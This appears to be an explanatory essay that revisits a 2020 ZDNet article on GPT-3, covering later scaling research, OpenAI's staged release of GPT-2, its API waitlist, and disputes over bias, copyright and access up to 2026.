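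ZDNet concluded that Megatron-Turing was the largest model ready for benchmark tests. But its April guide, *Ethics of AI*, had described Google's Switch-C, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Switch-C uses only a small part of its network for each token, so the two models' parameter counts aren't directly comparable.

The April guide also discussed whether such growth was worthwhile. ZDNet reported on *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues that became the center of a dispute at Google, which Gebru said had fired her. The title refers to programs that string words together by probability without regard to meaning. Bender and colleagues argued that larger models use more energy, and that their makers cannot properly document or clean the huge collections of training text, so prejudices in the text end up in the output.

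As an example of energy use, the guide cited a Google model whose training it said emitted 284 tons of carbon dioxide, 57 times one person's yearly share. This is misleading, because the estimate covered an automated search through many network designs as well as training. That same month, David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, put the search's actual emissions at about 3 tons. But they also estimated about 550 tons for GPT-3, which supports the guide's general point about energy.

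ZDNet also wrote that conventional wisdom considered artificial general intelligence (AI with human-like abilities in all areas) "many decades off, if it can ever be achieved". It named no source, but the description was fair for its time. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. In a similar survey in 2023, the date was 2047.

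### What happened next

The remark about goal-directed systems was the first to prove right. In early 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on good answers that people had written to prompts. People then ranked several answers from the model, and the researchers trained a second network to predict those rankings. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the model so that its answers earned high scores from the second network. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way.

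Ray's suggestion that more text might not help has held up poorly. In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported, based on more than 400 training runs, that current large models had been trained on far too little text for their size. Under earlier scaling laws, most additional computing power was best spent on a larger model, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and text should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about as much computing power as DeepMind had used for Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but was trained on far more text, and it did better on most benchmarks.

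| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

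L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Scaling cannot reduce the first term. With GPT-3's values, the second term is about 0.06 and the third about 0.25. These numbers are only a rough guide to GPT-3 because the constants come from DeepMind's data. Still, they suggest that GPT-3 had much more to gain from extra text than from extra parameters.

Better training text also helped. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better models. GPT-3 used about 30,000 times as much computing as their largest runs, so the balance could be different at full scale.

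From 2024, developers used reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning. A model works through a math or programming problem step by step, and training rewards it when the final answer passes a check. This is closer to how AlphaZero was trained than human feedback is, because an answer is right or wrong just as a game is won or lost. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time these models arrived. Models also began to use more computing while answering in those months, so it is hard to separate the causes.

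Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan is now chief science officer of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, meaning it predicts text better, but scores 137 on Anthropic's general measure of ability, against 149 for o3.

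OpenAI's own record now indicates that GPT-3 was not running into the limits of prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

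The slow years resemble what the GPT-3 researchers had feared. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses. OpenAI's progress in between must have come almost entirely from later stages of training. But the loss started falling faster in 2026, which could not have happened if the objective had been exhausted.

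gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artifact, since the test set is small. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely.

The record is weaker evidence for the effect of size itself, because OpenAI plotted its losses against dates rather than parameters or computing power. Ray was right that models would keep growing, but he had also reported that the computing power behind the largest models was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, it would have grown more than two-million-fold in the six years after GPT-3. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that McCandlish, now at Anthropic, has disclosed that most of the Claude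 models the company released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, or at most about 320 times GPT-3's total.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much reasoning models that anyone can download improved for reasons other than better prediction. Among models with the same pretraining loss, ability rose about half as fast as among the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to the leading companies' private models. If it does, Ray was right to single out the remark about goal-directed systems but wrong to suggest that prediction might be the wrong approach, because about half of the progress came from better prediction.

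## How OpenAI controlled access

When Ray's August article appeared, few readers could have tested GPT-3 themselves, because OpenAI ran the program on its own computers and chose who could use it. The company had restricted GPT-2 differently a year earlier, and Ray began his account of GPT-3's release with that episode.

### The staged release of GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it released a research paper, a much smaller version of the model, and code for generating text, but withheld the full model's weights, the training text and the training code. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abusive posts.

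OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some other researchers could build a similar model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss when such models should become public.

In May 2019, OpenAI began to call its approach "staged release". It would publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each, while outside partners examined the unreleased versions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions.

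| Released | Parameters | Credibility score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last two steps each roughly doubled the number of parameters, but the first added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. OpenAI wrote that this small gain made it more inclined to release the full model. It was comparing each version with the one already public, so its argument could justify a release even if people found the text very convincing, as they often did. In August, OpenAI had reported that 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles, as someone running a disinformation campaign would.

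Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California, showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. They tested this with white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. OpenAI built a program that detected about 95 percent of the full model's text, but warned that this was too inaccurate to use alone. For example, if 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written, a detector that correctly classifies 95 percent of both human and machine-written posts would catch 95 of the 100. It would also flag 495 of the 9,900 human posts, so about five in six of the posts it flags would be human-written.

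When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no actual cases, though it admitted that it could not know of every threat. The finding is also limited because the public had only had the smaller versions until then. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, so withholding the full model could not have worked for much longer.

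### Ray's wording

Ray wrote in *What is GPT-3?* that OpenAI had at first refused to release the most capable version of GPT-2, "saying it was too dangerous to release into the wild". He correctly gave the reason as the risk of mass-produced false and misleading text. But OpenAI's announcement did not use the words "too dangerous". OpenAI wrote of "concerns about malicious applications" and said it was unsure of its decision, and Ray's version leaves out that uncertainty. The stronger wording was common in the press, as in ITPro's *OpenAI launches language tool once deemed 'too dangerous to make public'*.

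Ray also described OpenAI as famous, or infamous, for "the release practices of its code". Later in the article, he pointed readers to GPT-2's source code, which by then they could download along with the model. The weights mattered more than the code, though a newcomer could easily conclude from Ray's article that the code was what OpenAI had kept secret. The code specifies which calculations the network performs, but the weights hold what it learned in training. Without them, the code that OpenAI published in February was of little use for running the full model. OpenAI also withheld the training code and the training text, presumably because someone who had both could have produced similar weights by paying for the computing.

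### The API and the waitlist

OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages by size. It offered GPT-3 at full size from the start and expanded the number of users instead. Ray explained that there would be no download this time, only an API, and coined the label "language-model-as-a-service". OpenAI (2020) described the process in its announcement of the API, which it updated that September:

1. A developer joins the waitlist and tells OpenAI what they want to build.
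2. If OpenAI approves, the developer can send prompts to the model and receive its text.
3. Before the product goes live, OpenAI reviews it. The company asks who will use the product, how risky it is, and how the developer plans to deal with misuse.
4. OpenAI can cut off access later if the product causes harm.

The review also considers how much freedom a product gives its users. A tool that produces large amounts of text from any prompt is easier to abuse than one with a narrow purpose and a person checking the results. By this standard, Sapling's customer service software should be safer than AI Dungeon, whose players can type whatever they want.

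In response to Ray's questions about this arrangement, an OpenAI spokesperson told him that "There is no 'undo button' with open source", whereas an API let the company control how people used GPT-3 and "roll back access if needed". This argument is sound for the model itself, because nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them. OpenAI had already given up the ability to recall GPT-2 by releasing its weights. But rolling back API access doesn't remove text that a customer has already generated and posted, and OpenAI has to notice the abuse before it can stop it.

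OpenAI told Ray that it had received tens of thousands of applications and was being "judicious" about access. Ray asked when the test period would end, and the company answered "not anytime soon". It said it needed to consider the effects on businesses and people, and was in no rush given GPT-3's limitations.

Ray was somewhat skeptical of the safety explanation. He wrote that OpenAI had chosen an API partly to keep "bad actors" from misusing GPT-3 and partly "to make money". He marked this as the company's account with the words "claims OpenAI", and gave the commercial motive equal weight. OpenAI had been open about that motive, listing income to pay for research first among its three reasons for choosing an API and misuse last. Ray's sentence left out the second reason, that models this large are expensive and difficult to run, so a free download would have helped few organizations apart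 from big companies. He made the same point elsewhere in the article, but as a drawback of GPT-3.

Both motives led to the same policy, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered. A company would keep the weights private whether it was worried about spam or wanted to sell access, but it would have more reason to approve customers one by one if it was worried about spam. The waitlist is therefore better evidence of caution than the API is, although a shortage of computing power could also have caused the waitlist.

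### Bias

Anima Anandkumar, an AI scientist at Nvidia, objected to the release on the day OpenAI announced the API. In a tweet that Ray reproduced, she wrote that she was "disturbed to see this released with no accountability on bias". She said OpenAI had trained the model on text from Reddit full of racism and sexism and that the output of such models was "shockingly biased".

Anandkumar's description of the training text was imprecise. For GPT-2, OpenAI had used Reddit only as a source of links, and most of GPT-3's text came from Common Crawl. Her main point doesn't depend on this, since Common Crawl also contains plenty of prejudice. OpenAI's own researchers had disclosed bias in GPT-3 before her tweet. When they gave the model openings such as "The detective was a" and compared the likely continuations, 83 percent of the 388 occupations they tested leaned towards a male word. This disclosure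 fell short of accountability, though, because it didn't commit the company to any action.

Ray asked OpenAI about her criticism. The company answered that "fairness and misuse are concerns of ours" and that this was one reason for starting with an API and a private test. It said it would not support uses it judged harmful, such as harassment, radicalization and spam. It also said that an internal "red team" constantly tried to break the filter that screens GPT-3's output, to learn how and why the model produced bad text, and that a "blue team" worked on measuring and reducing bias.

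Most of this reply is about misuse rather than bias. OpenAI can refuse customers who intend to harass people, but bias can appear even when a well-meaning company uses GPT-3 to answer job applicants, and a waitlist only limits how many people encounter it. The blue team's work was more relevant, but OpenAI gave Ray no measurements or target, and he did not report asking for any. He did tell readers that academics had already documented bias in GPT-2, and he explained that the problem would persist because a program that mirrors its training text also mirrors the prejudices in it.

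### Opacity, tuning and copyright

Ray's remaining objections were practical concerns for businesses. He wrote that GPT-3, as a cloud service, is "a black box", and that its customers have no idea how it arrives at its output. He thought this was especially risky given GPT-3's bias, and added that intermediaries like Sapling might make it even harder to see how the output was produced. He printed no answer from OpenAI on this point.

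The objection combines two problems. First, nobody, including OpenAI, could explain in detail why GPT-3's 175 billion parameters produced a particular answer, and being able to download the model would not have changed that. Second, outsiders could not examine the parameters, keep a fixed copy of the model, or measure its bias without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI said it was "constantly upgrading" the technology behind the API, so a prompt that a customer had tested carefully might later give different results. The company had an academic access program, but at first it admitted only a very limited number of researchers.

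Ray considered it "more pressing" that a business could not tune GPT-3 with its own data. This contradicts OpenAI's announcement that customers could improve performance by "training on a dataset (small or large) of examples you provide". Ray may have been describing what most customers could do in practice. The announcement covered a family of models, and OpenAI did not say in it which models could be trained or which customers could train them. Ray suggested that Sapling and similar companies might adapt GPT-3 for particular industries.

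Ray did get an answer about copyright. GPT-3 sometimes memorizes text from the web, so a company could publish someone else's protected work without knowing it. OpenAI told him that the copyright in GPT-3's text "belongs to the user, not to OpenAI". That settles ownership between OpenAI and its customer, but it doesn't help a customer whose text turns out to be a copy of a novelist's paragraph, because OpenAI cannot give away the novelist's rights. Ray reasonably wrote that what the answer meant in practice "remains to be seen", but he didn't point out that it failed to address his question. The issue reached the courts in December 2023, when The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft and alleged that their products could reproduce its articles almost word for word.

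### How access changed

On 22 September 2020, about a month after Ray's article, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3 for use in its own products. OpenAI (2020) announced the same deal without the word "exclusive" and stressed that customers would keep their access through the API. In *OpenAI Exclusively Licensed Its Language-Generating Software to Microsoft*, OpenAI spokesperson Kelly Sims told Vice, "Nothing changes for our current or future users". A Microsoft spokesperson told Gizmodo that the license gave the company "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model", while everyone else could only send prompts.

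The deal supports Ray's decision to name money as a motive. It does not refute the safety argument, since OpenAI can hold one known partner to a contract but not anonymous downloaders. However, neither company explained when announcing the deal whether Microsoft's products would have to pass the review that other developers faced. Ray's August article mentions Microsoft only as the owner of the cloud service on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, so it would not have prepared readers for the deal.

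Competition also made OpenAI's control less important. In August 2021, Ray reported that AI21 Labs was letting anyone sign up to use Jurassic, its rival to GPT-3, with "no wait list". By then he was calling OpenAI's arrangement "fairly restrictive". AI21 still limited how much text people could generate and required developers to get its approval before launching a commercial product.

OpenAI dropped its waitlist three months later, on 18 November 2021. This was about 15 months after the "not anytime soon" statement. OpenAI (2021) credited its progress on safeguards, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions better, and did not mention competitors. The timing suggests that competition may have played a part, but does not prove it. Developers still had to live in a supported country, and OpenAI continued to review applications. It also banned several kinds of content,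 including political campaigning and adult material.

OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3 in stages. Around mid-2021, it opened fine-tuning of three smaller models to everyone with API access, but customers had to apply to tune the largest, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning Beta Release*, a notice on its user forum. On 14 December 2021, in *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021), OpenAI announced that all API customers could fine-tune GPT-3. It said that fewer than 100 examples were enough to see a benefit, and that one customer had raised its share of correct outputs from 83 to 95 percent. These are OpenAI's own success stories. The change answered Ray's objection about tuning, but the tuned models stayed on OpenAI's computers and were still a black box to customers.

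According to *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025, when it released two under the name gpt-oss. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it repeated its warning to Ray that it would be unable "to revoke access" once the models were out. This time, before the release, it fine-tuned the larger model for biological and cyber misuse, as an attacker might, and found that the fine-tuned model stayed below its threshold for high risk. It also argued that existing open models were nearly as capable in biology, much as it had compared each version of GPT-2 with the previous one.

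OpenAI still controls access to its most capable models. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that in September 2026 the company planned to release its Astra model widely but reserve the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers. That November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI described safety reviews that a model must pass before employees can use it and again before the public can. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* that OpenAI had delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because they needed more time to meet its safety standards.
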